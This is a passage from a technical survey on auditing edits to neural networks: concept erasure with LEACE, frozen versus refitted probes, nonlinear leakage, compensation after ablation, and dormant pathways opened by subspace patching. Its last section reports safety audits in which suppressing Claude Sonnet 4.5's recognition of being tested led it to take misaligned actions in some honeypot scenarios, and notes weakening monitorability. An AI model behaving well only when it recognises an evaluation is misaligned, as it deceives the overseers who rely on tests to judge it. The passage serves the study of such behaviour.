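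Testing on the fitting data can't show whether the feature is gone from new data, because LEACE's guarantee always holds exactly on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues therefore used images from different people to fit the edit, to train the classifiers that try to recover the feature, and to measure the result. How much of the feature survives on new data depends largely on the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. In He and colleagues' chest X-ray study, one group contained only about 100 X-rays with a tube, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions.

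An erasure fitted on a large sample still needs testing on new data. Neeraj and Sarkar fitted LEACE on 200,000 jets. They decided beforehand to count an erasure as complete only if a new linear probe, tested on other jets, stayed within a small margin of chance. Four of nine erasures failed. For jet mass, they used 20 equally common ranges, so chance was 5%. Their limit was 7.2%, but the probe was right 9.9% of the time. Although the four failed erasures reduced the model's accuracy by 12 to 27 points, far more than random erasures did, Neeraj and Sarkar drew no conclusions from them about what the model relies on.

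### Frozen and refitted probes

An auditor can test a removal with a frozen probe, trained on activations from before the edit, or a refitted probe, trained on the edited activations. The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier four-point example, projecting out a probe's weights makes that probe's output the same for every point, but a refitted probe still classifies three of the four correctly.

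In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on edits meant to remove information about which language a text is in. Earlier researchers had reported that suppressing language-related directions in a model's middle layers improves its reasoning in many languages. Punglia and colleagues asked whether such directions capture the difference between languages, whether projecting them out removes the language information, and whether the edit improves the model's answers.

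The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and the same maths problems in eleven languages. The directions came from 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset, machine-translated from English. The tests used MGSM, a set of 250 school-level problems with professional translations. All activations came from the last token of the prompt.

The study built the subspace in two ways. The mean-based method averages the activations for each language and takes the directions that separate the averages. Eleven languages give at most ten such directions. The within-problem method subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem, scales the remainders to equal length and takes their leading principal components. The two controls were a random subspace and the leading principal components of the activations, computed without language labels.

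Each subspace's share of the difference between languages was measured by taking the vector from a problem's activation in one language to its activation in another and finding how much of the vector's squared length lay inside the subspace. The share was lowest around the middle of each model or a little later. At those layers, ten directions captured 24 to 45% on MGSM with the mean-based method and 30 to 46% with the within-problem method, so more than half of the difference lay outside each subspace. Directions found without labels captured slightly more than the mean-based ones in two of the four models, so a high share doesn't prove that a subspace is specific to language.

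Then they projected out ten directions at one such layer in each model and trained probes to identify the language. They kept all translations of a problem in the same split, so no probe was tested on a problem it had been trained on. Every frozen probe was 100% accurate before the edit. The table gives the frozen probes' accuracy after the edit and the lowest accuracy of any refitted probe across all the layers, numbers of directions and strengths tested.

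| Model | Frozen: mean-based | Frozen: within-problem | Frozen: no labels | Frozen: random | Refitted: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 99.9% |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 9%. The refitted probes show that three of the models still had almost all of their information about language after the mean-based projection. An auditor with only the frozen probe would wrongly conclude that the projection had removed most of it.

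Low accuracy from a frozen probe doesn't even show that the developer picked the right directions, because projecting out the unlabelled ones lowered accuracy at least as much in two of the models. One reason is that removing any large component of the activation changes the probe's scores for all the languages. If the average activation has a component in the subspace, projection also shifts each score by a constant. The frozen probe may then give the wrong language the highest score even though the languages are still well separated. Removing more directions also doesn't always lower a frozen probe's accuracy further. In R1-Distill, accuracy was 92.5% after removing ten within-problem directions and 99.5% after removing 100.

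The full mean-based projection makes the language averages equal on the MATH problems used to fit it, because ten directions are enough to contain every difference between eleven averages. But the refitted probes learned from MGSM, where the averages are different. They probably succeeded because the linear guardedness theorem's guarantee didn't carry over to a new set of problems, which would be consistent with the theorem. If so, an auditor who tested the edit only on MATH would have missed the failure.

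These probe tests edited one layer at a time and didn't pass the result on to later layers, so they don't show whether the model would use the remaining information. To test this, Punglia and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved the MGSM problems. Their reference edit, applied only while the model reads the prompt, subtracts 30% of the component in the subspace in layers 10 to 19 and adds 30% in layers 20 to 27, where the model prepares its output. They tried 37 variants with different subspaces, formulas, numbers of directions and strengths. They counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and in the language of the question.

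| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Most accurate: ten mean-based directions, half the reference dose | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Most successes: one mean-based direction, reference dose | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate edit raised accuracy by three points, but the model switched language so often that successes fell by almost nine points. Twelve of the 37 variants raised accuracy, but only three raised successes. The best of those three, which gained 1.6 points, still needs confirmation because Punglia and colleagues chose and evaluated it on the same problems. The limit of 512 tokens per answer also affected the scores, since 79% of the Telugu answers reached it even without an edit.

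Changing the prompt had a similar effect without editing the activations. When the worked examples and the answer cue were in English but the question was not, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.8 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 points. So a rise in accuracy after the projection is weak evidence that the edit removed language from the model's reasoning.

### What linear guardedness leaves open

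Even if a refitted linear probe falls to chance on new data, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the feature. On the celebrity faces described earlier, linear classifiers did little better than chance after LEACE. Small neural networks that He and colleagues trained still scored between 0.863 and 0.903, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that different tests can give conflicting results for the same small network. The networks are autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them. In 30 of them, two features, A and B, had exactly opposite directions. The table compares three ways of removing B. The middle column shows how well the network's output for B ranks inputs that contain B above those that don't.

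| Edit | Ranking score for B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| Train the output for B towards zero, with the encoder fixed | 0.504 | 0.020 |

The last edit leaves B in the hidden activations, which an auditor who can see only outputs would miss. Its outputs are the best of any edit, since they suppress B and leave A alone. But restoring a single bias to its value before the edit raised the score for B to 0.820.

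Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder change too and trained the network only on its other 15 outputs. This reduced B's contribution to the hidden activations to almost nothing, because B interfered with the reconstruction of the other features. A refitted linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.508, which is close to chance, but a classifier built from many small decision trees still scored 0.718, so some trace of B remained. Adding noise of about 10% of the activations' usual size hid this trace, lowering the classifier's score to 0.506. How much such a trace matters depends on whether anything in the model, or anyone with access to the activations, can read values that precisely.

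Information can also leak through a later classifier that is linear except for its final choice of class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers a developer who erases gender from a model's activations and then trains a classifier on them for another task. The paper starts from log-linear guardedness, which is linear guardedness against logistic-regression classifiers.

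If the other task has only two classes, they prove that its predictions can't reveal more about gender than the guarantee already allows. The proof assumes that every classifier reports one of two levels of confidence. Predicting the task from the activations and then gender from that prediction is then equivalent to applying a single classifier of the same kind to the activations, and guardedness limits how well such a classifier can predict gender.

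With more than two classes, the proof no longer works. Take four equally common points, one in each quadrant:

| Activation | Feature | Class chosen by a later classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | no | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 3 |
| (1, −1) | no | 4 |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the feature is linearly guarded. A four-class classifier can still identify the quadrant by using the four points as its weight vectors and choosing the class with the largest dot product. The quadrant determines the feature, since classes 1 and 3 mean "yes" and classes 2 and 4 mean "no". The classifier can do this because choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is a linear function of the activation.

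Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies, after using an orthogonal projection to hide gender in BERT's representations. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less information about gender than the original representations contained. The researchers then searched for the sets of labels that leaked the most, and found that four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. This is a worst case, because they chose the labels to reveal gender rather than to describe professions. But a language model has many thousands of output tokens and nonlinear blocks before the output, so guardedness at one layer doesn't show that the rest of the model can't use the feature.

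An edited activation can still reveal the removed feature to someone who already knows something else about the case. Suppose that half of all applicants are qualified and half are men, independently, and that the edited activation is a single number, which is 1 for qualified women and unqualified men and 0 for everyone else. Both values are equally common among men and women, so no classifier, linear or not, can predict gender from the number alone better than chance. But someone who also knows whether the applicant is qualified can determine their gender with certainty.

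He and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in the chest X-rays described earlier, where LEACE was meant to hide whether a patient has a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Ranking patients by this diagnosis alone predicts who has a tube, with a score of about 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.11)/2, or 0.886 with unrounded figures. The best attack on the erased embeddings scored 0.804. An auditor comparing these scores might conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

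But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where knowing it doesn't help and chance is 0.5. The comparison over all patients can also favour the wrong method. He et al.'s alternative to LEACE, which removes the average difference within each diagnosis group, appeared to leak more over all patients (0.857 against 0.804) but was about equal within the groups (0.767 against 0.771). Another published method, which subtracts the average difference over the whole population, made the embeddings leak more within the groups than they had before editing.

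For the résumé screener, this means testing whether linear and nonlinear probes can recover gender among applicants with similar qualifications. The test requires labels for both gender and qualifications.

### Claims, tests and access

| Claim | Test after unit ablation | Test after projection | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer made the stated edit | The listed write vectors are zero | *U*ᵀ*h*′ = 0 at the edited layer, or *U*ᵀ*W*′ = 0 for all weights that write to the stream | Edited weights or activations, and the list or *U* |
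| Nothing else changed | All other weights match the original | *W* − *W*′ = *UU*ᵀ*W* | Original and edited weights |
| The edit targets the feature | The units respond to the feature on new data; for dictionary features, the ablation carries over to another dictionary | A subspace estimated from separate data is similar | Original model, labelled data and any dictionary used |
| An existing probe no longer works | Frozen probe | Frozen probe | Activations before and after the edit, and labels |
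| A linear classifier can't recover the feature | Refitted linear probe on new data | Refitted linear probe on new data | Edited activations, and labelled data not used for the edit |
| Common nonlinear classifiers can't recover it | Refitted neural networks and decision trees | The same | The same |
| A later classifier doesn't leak it | Predict the feature from that classifier's outputs | The same | The classifier's outputs, and labels |
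| The activations reveal nothing beyond the task | Refitted probes within each task group | The same | Edited activations, and labels for the feature and the task |
| No trace of the feature remains | No test can establish this | No test can establish this | – |

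## What a change in behaviour shows about the removed part

Researchers often remove part of a network to find out what that part does, and treat the size of the change in behaviour as a measure of its importance. This can underestimate the importance of an ablated unit, because other components may make up for the loss. It can also overestimate the importance of a subspace if editing it opens a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use.

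### Compensation and the Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the later layers.

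McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since an ablation also removes information that later layers use. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less once the layer that had raised it was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

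Earlier researchers had noticed backup components in GPT-2 small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. But the model in this experiment was trained without dropout, so the effect can arise without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe how the response of MLP layers to an ablation can mislead a researcher. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score, and a later component reads that output and subtracts 7, for a net contribution of 3. If zeroing the earlier component leaves the later one with nothing to cancel, the score falls by only 3. That is the edit's actual effect on the score, but it badly understates what the component was writing to the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda found such cancellation in small sets of MLP neurons, and traced another part of the self-repair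 to normalization.

### Backups that matter only after the ablation

The best-known case of compensation comes from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads contribute most to copying that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating all three changes the margin between the two names' scores, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight other heads, identified as backups in earlier research, compensate. Ablating the three heads together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

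Gong and colleagues look for such backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already removed. They rank the heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. This ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight backups from 141 candidates, where chance is 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

The backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads at a similar depth, causing similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The heads that the method selected also do much of the repair, since holding them at their original outputs after the ablation sharply reduced the margin.

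Gong and colleagues prove that a backup unit and an irrelevant one can have the same activation and gradient, and the same effect when ablated alone. Rankings computed from those measurements to choose units for ablation, including the attribution scores described earlier, therefore cannot distinguish the two. To identify the backups, an auditor has to remove the main units first and measure again.

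### Every ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed a different account, in which nothing switches on after an ablation. They studied what they call the core, the one or two neurons that carry more than half of a model's true/false verdict. Their data pairs each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts.

Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on a statement and *a*′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and their difference is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Setting the neuron's activation to a value *v* gives the dose

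> λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

The neuron keeps its own activation at λ = 1 and takes its partner's at λ = −1. At λ = 0, its activation is the midpoint between the two, which carries no information about whether the statement is true.

Most ablations don't land at 0. Suppose the neuron's average over the dataset is 4, and take two true statements with their false partners:

| *a* (true statement) | *a*′ (false partner) | *m* | Δ | Dose from mean ablation | Dose from zero ablation |
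|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 | −1 | −1 | −9 |

Mean ablation removes the signal exactly for the first pair, but for the second it gives the true statement the activation of the false one. Zero ablation overshoots the false statement's value in both rows, and by far more where the two activations are close together. It can also strengthen the signal it was meant to remove. On the false statement of the first pair, *a* is 2 and *a*′ is 6, so zeroing the neuron gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal.

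Ahmad and colleagues then asked what a downstream direction, such as a neuron in a later layer, does at each dose. They set the core to the dose, gave the downstream direction the activation it has on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. This fall is the direction's contribution *E*. It is positive if the direction supports the right answer and negative if the direction opposes it. Between λ = −1 and 1, they found that *E* follows a straight line:

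> *E* = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the contribution that remains when the core carries no signal, and γ is the change in contribution per unit of dose. A direction with positive γ passes on the core's signal and is called a relay, while one with negative γ works against the signal and is called a counterweight.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B whose write vector points towards the word "wrong". On true statements it contributes −1.42 to the margin in the intact model, and +0.47 when the core has a dose of −1. A line through these two values gives own = −0.47 and γ = −0.95. (The published fits use three doses and a single slope for true and false statements, so they differ slightly.)

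| Dose of the core | Calculation | Contribution of the counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.47 − 0.95 | −1.42 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −0.47 + 0.95 | about +0.47 |

Removing the core's signal therefore raises this neuron's contribution by 0.95, which offsets part of the damage. According to the line, the neuron's contribution to the answer was already negative in the intact model and is less negative after the ablation. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models might wrongly conclude that the neuron had started to support the answer.

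Across the four models, 68 of 81 downstream directions had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues froze the fitted lines and then measured the contributions at two new doses, +½ and −½. The median prediction error was 9% of each direction's range. Normalization, which Rushing and Nanda had credited with part of the repair, explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad's team checked.

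### Whether the opposition comes first

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like repair is a reduction in opposition that existed before any ablation. The evidence varies across models. In the intact Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest opposing component contributes −5.7, summed over true and false statements, against a model total of 18.8. In Llama-3-8B the figures are −0.10 and 7.8, so any opposition there is very slight.

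Their account also seems to conflict with that of Gong and colleagues, who treat backups as dormant until the main heads fail. But a unit that follows the law can also look dormant. If own is 1 and γ is −1, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 once the signal is gone. The accounts differ in what they predict as the signal is gradually removed. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, while that of a counterweight should rise steadily. Gong and colleagues compared only the intact model with the fully ablated one, so their results fit both accounts. Ahmad and colleagues tried intermediate doses, and on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with negative slopes. That favours a steady response, at least for those seven.

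The law's scope is unknown. Apart from the name task, all the evidence comes from tasks in which the model classifies short statements as true or false, with the answer read from a single token. The 81 directions have weights that favour or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays needn't hold for the rest of the network. The line also bends beyond a dose of −1, and zero ablation may fall in that range.

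The weights can help predict compensation. The magnitude of γ tended to be larger when a core neuron's write vector more closely matched the weights with which a downstream direction reads the stream, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This match doesn't predict the sign of γ, so it can suggest which units to test but can't replace the test.

### An edit that opens a dormant pathway

Editing a subspace can produce the reverse error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined subspace patching, which gives an activation the component along *v* that it has on another input:

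> patched *h* = *h* + (*h*′·*v* − *h*·*v*)*v*

Here *h* is the activation on the current input and *h*′ is the activation on the other input. Even if the model then behaves as if it had received the other input, *v* may not be where the model stores the difference between the two.

A network with three hidden units shows why this can be wrong. For an input *x*, the units have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

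> 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = *x*

Unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 also holds the input, but it is disconnected, meaning that the output ignores it. Unit 2 is dormant. It is always 0, although the output would change if it did. The table shows what happens when *x* is 1 and the other input is 5.

| Patch along | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
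| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 equally, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone doesn't change the output, but patching along *v*, a direction that combines them, works as well as patching unit 3. The component along *v* differs between the inputs only because unit 1 differs. Patching along *v* also moves unit 2, which changes the output through a route the network never uses without the patch.

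The same thing can happen with projection. Projecting *v* out of (*x*, 0, *x*) gives (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output becomes −*x* + *x* = 0. The output no longer depends on the input, but unit 3 still holds the input unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that *v* had carried the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, again using sentences with two names. They swapped the order of the names, for example from "Mary and John" to "John and Mary", and looked for a direction that represents the position of the repeated name. Earlier work had identified the attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write this information and the heads from layer 9 on that read it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute nothing important.

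The experiment used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the intended answer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the margin between the right and wrong names. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it tends to prefer the wrong name.

| Patched part | Fall in the margin | Answers flipped |
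|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching all the neurons in the MLP block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction among them removed almost half of the margin by which the model favoured it. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the patch's effect. It should have made no difference if the direction represents something the model uses, and the loss is what one would expect if the patch worked through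 a dormant pathway.

The problem may also affect permanent edits. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small change to the block's output weights. Such a change can alter a fact the model recalls even if that block never stored it. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts at layers that didn't seem to hold them.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

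Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

They argue that the test for an illusion would also reject faithful explanations, and use the three-unit network to show this. The part of unit 3's direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector in the patching formula moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching unit 3 moves it to 5. Unit 3 therefore keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would count it as an illusion.

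The 20% depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that the vector spans, which requires rescaling it to length one and returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. This doesn't vindicate the test, because the combination of units 1 and 2 also gives 5 after rescaling. A network with a single output responds to only one direction, so every patch that passes the test ends up on the same line, and the toy network can't show whether the test works.

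Wu and colleagues' more general point still holds. Inputs naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and nothing in training prevents a useful direction from containing some of that variation. A disconnected part is therefore a reason to suspect that the pathway is artificial, but it doesn't prove it.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring a patch's effect by the change in margin, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the margin by about 50% without changing any answer. In GPT-2, the 46.7% fall in the margin flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything in the block. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently shifts the margin by half matters even if it flips no answers by itself.

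Both groups conclude that the MLP block holds almost no information about name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, it flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The groups disagree about whether the patch's effect reveals a latent structure worth knowing about or misleads the researcher. Neither disputes the comparison with the whole block, which is the important result for learning what the unedited model relies on.

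### Learned directions that do more than the whole activation

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz turn that comparison into a general check. A learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation does, even though the entire activation includes everything along that direction. They ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the way the direction was learned.

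Let Δ now be the change in the activation vector from one input to the other, and *w* the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching along a direction *d* of length one has the effect

> (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

Patching the whole activation has the effect *w*·Δ. If a set of orthogonal directions spans the space, the effects of patching each one add up to that total. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

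In a two-dimensional example, Δ is (1, 0) and *w* is (1, 1), so patching the whole activation has an effect of 1.

| Direction | Effect |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), the change itself | 1 |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | 0 |
| (0.92, 0.38), halfway between Δ and *w* | 1.21 |
| (−0.38, 0.92), at right angles to that | −0.21 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect of any direction, but it isn't a better description of what changed, because the extra 0.21 comes from moving the second coordinate, which the input never changes. If *w* is (0, 1), the whole activation has no effect, while the direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 0.5. This is the simplest case of a dormant pathway. Training that rewards a larger effect favours such halfway directions.

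Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has the same effect as changing the input. For directions trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large. When they trained from the same random starting directions with a loss that targeted the true effect, the median effect was within 3% of it. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

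In six smaller models, directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect on the output than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the directions changed the output even though copying the whole activation showed no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input, but a researcher can't tell from the learned effect alone that the place is unused.

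In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies a film review that contains the word "cherished". Copying the whole activation at that word in layer 10 from a negative review produced 9% of the effect of changing the input, while patching along the learned direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention patterns at their original values, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9%. Patching along that direction had worked mainly by changing how strongly later words attended to "cherished", and copying the whole activation hardly changed this.

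The difference of means, which involves no such training, stayed close to the whole activation's effect, with 0.88 times that effect when summed over the places tested. A direction halfway between it and the gradient had 2.11 times the effect. Directions found by maximizing a change in behaviour therefore most need to be compared with the whole activation. The experiments copied components between inputs and didn't delete them, but moving an activation to a reference point *r* is also a patch, with *r* as the source, so the matching comparison is to replace the whole activation with *r*.

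A direction can be right even if copying it has a larger effect than copying the whole activation. Copying Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream has an effect of 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole activation, but they present other evidence that the model uses that direction. The excess shows only that the size of the effect overstates what the network does there. Compensation can also lower the effect of copying the whole activation, so that effect is an imperfect measure of importance too.

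### Removing what a probe reads

Choosing directions with a probe avoids selecting them for a large effect on behaviour, but the model may not use them. Tiwari and colleagues found in September 2026 that a truth probe put weight on largely different dictionary features from the ones the model's answer was most sensitive to.

Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe shifted the probe's output by 24%. Ablating features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model shifted it by only 5%, but flipped at least twice as many of the model's answers. Judging a removal by the change in the probe's output would therefore have favoured the edit that was less effective at changing the model's answers.

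The gap in flipped answers was smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues hadn't used to choose the features. On those statements, ablating the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. So the probe-only features also affect the answer, and the headline figure of up to 27% partly reflects larger sets of features.

Removing truth features from a model instructed to answer deceptively changed its answers to 90 of 800 statements. Of these, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy didn't rise. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the features control the answer, but the same pattern would appear if the features simply favoured the word "True" whatever the statement. The experiment gives good evidence that the features affect the output and weaker evidence that the model uses them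 to represent truth.

Ablating more features didn't always strengthen the effect. The share of flipped answers peaked at about 96 shared features and then fell, because lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. A small effect from a large ablation can therefore mean that the removed parts were cancelling one another.

### Controls for each method

Both methods need the random controls described earlier and a check that the edited model still gives valid answers. For instance, Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that every output was still "True" or "False". The other controls depend on which error each method is prone to.

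| Method | Control | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Unit ablation | Measure the other units again after the ablation, then ablate those whose effect grew | Calling a unit unimportant because a backup replaced it |
| Unit ablation | Hold later components at their values from the intact run | Confusing what the unit contributes with how the rest of the model responds |
| Unit ablation | Use matched pairs of inputs and several doses, including λ = 0 | Reversing or strengthening a signal instead of removing it |
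| Subspace edit | Make the same replacement for the whole activation at the same place | Crediting the network with an effect that the choice of direction produced |
| Subspace edit inside an MLP block | Repeat the edit without the part of the direction that the output weights ignore | Mistaking a dormant pathway for one the model uses |
| Subspace edit with a learned direction | Fit the direction on many examples and test it on others | Finding a direction that only forces particular answers |
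| Either, with parts chosen from a probe | Measure the model's answers as well as the probe's output | Removing what the probe reads and leaving what the model uses |

If ablating ten "gender neurons" in the résumé screener leaves the gap in interview rates unchanged, the engineer should look for other neurons whose effect grew after the ablation, and ablate those too, before concluding that the original ten don't matter. If projecting out a direction closes the gap, the engineer should take matched résumés that differ only in gender and copy the whole activation from one to the other at the same layer and token. If copying the activation hardly changes the scores but the projection changes them a lot, the projection is probably not removing something the screener relied on at that point.

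## Suppressing evaluation awareness in safety audits

Before releasing a language model, developers test how it behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm. A model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in real use. Some developers therefore suppress the model's evaluation awareness, its recognition that someone is testing it, and check whether it then behaves worse. The model may state this awareness in its reasoning or answer, or represent it internally without stating it.

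Auditors can't always discard the responses that mention a test, because few may remain. Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test may also become less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

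### Subtracting a fixed vector

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the basic procedure. A researcher runs two short prompts through the model. One describes the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other as an AI having a conversation. Subtracting the second prompt's activation at the final token from the first's gives a vector *v*. During the audit, the researcher subtracts a multiple of *v* from the activation at every token:

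> *h*′ = *h* − *αv*

This moves every activation by the same amount, unlike projection. Suppose *v* has length one and the activations' component along it averages 5 in tests and 1 in ordinary conversations.

| Edit | Component in a test | Component in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Subtract 4*v* | 1 | −3 |
| Subtract 8*v* | −3 | −7 |
| Project out *v* | 0 | 0 |
| Set the component to 1 | 1 | 1 |

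Subtracting 4*v* makes a test look like a conversation along this direction, but subtracting 8*v* overshoots and puts the model in a state that neither situation normally produces. The right strength therefore depends on the gap between the averages, but Anthropic chose the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that didn't badly damage the model's coherence.

For both Sonnet 4.5 and the later Opus 4.6, Anthropic subtracted fixed vectors and didn't project anything out. Ten of the fourteen vectors for Sonnet 4.5 were the directions of dictionary features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic subtracted a fixed multiple of each direction whether or not its feature was active, so this differs from ablating the feature.

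### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The main test consisted of 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to act badly. Anthropic also used a test of research sabotage and one involving financial crimes. The last two columns of the table give the rates of misaligned actions for the edited model and for its unedited predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The unedited Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any of the three tests.

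| Test | Unedited responses that mention a test | Sonnet 4.5, edited | Sonnet 4, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all fourteen vectors significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but only some made it misbehave. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten randomly chosen dictionary directions, scaled to the same length as the other dictionary directions. The random directions reduced stated awareness less and caused no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses. The misbehavior therefore probably depended on which directions were subtracted, not just on the strength of the disturbance. The control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs because Anthropic didn't scale them to that length.

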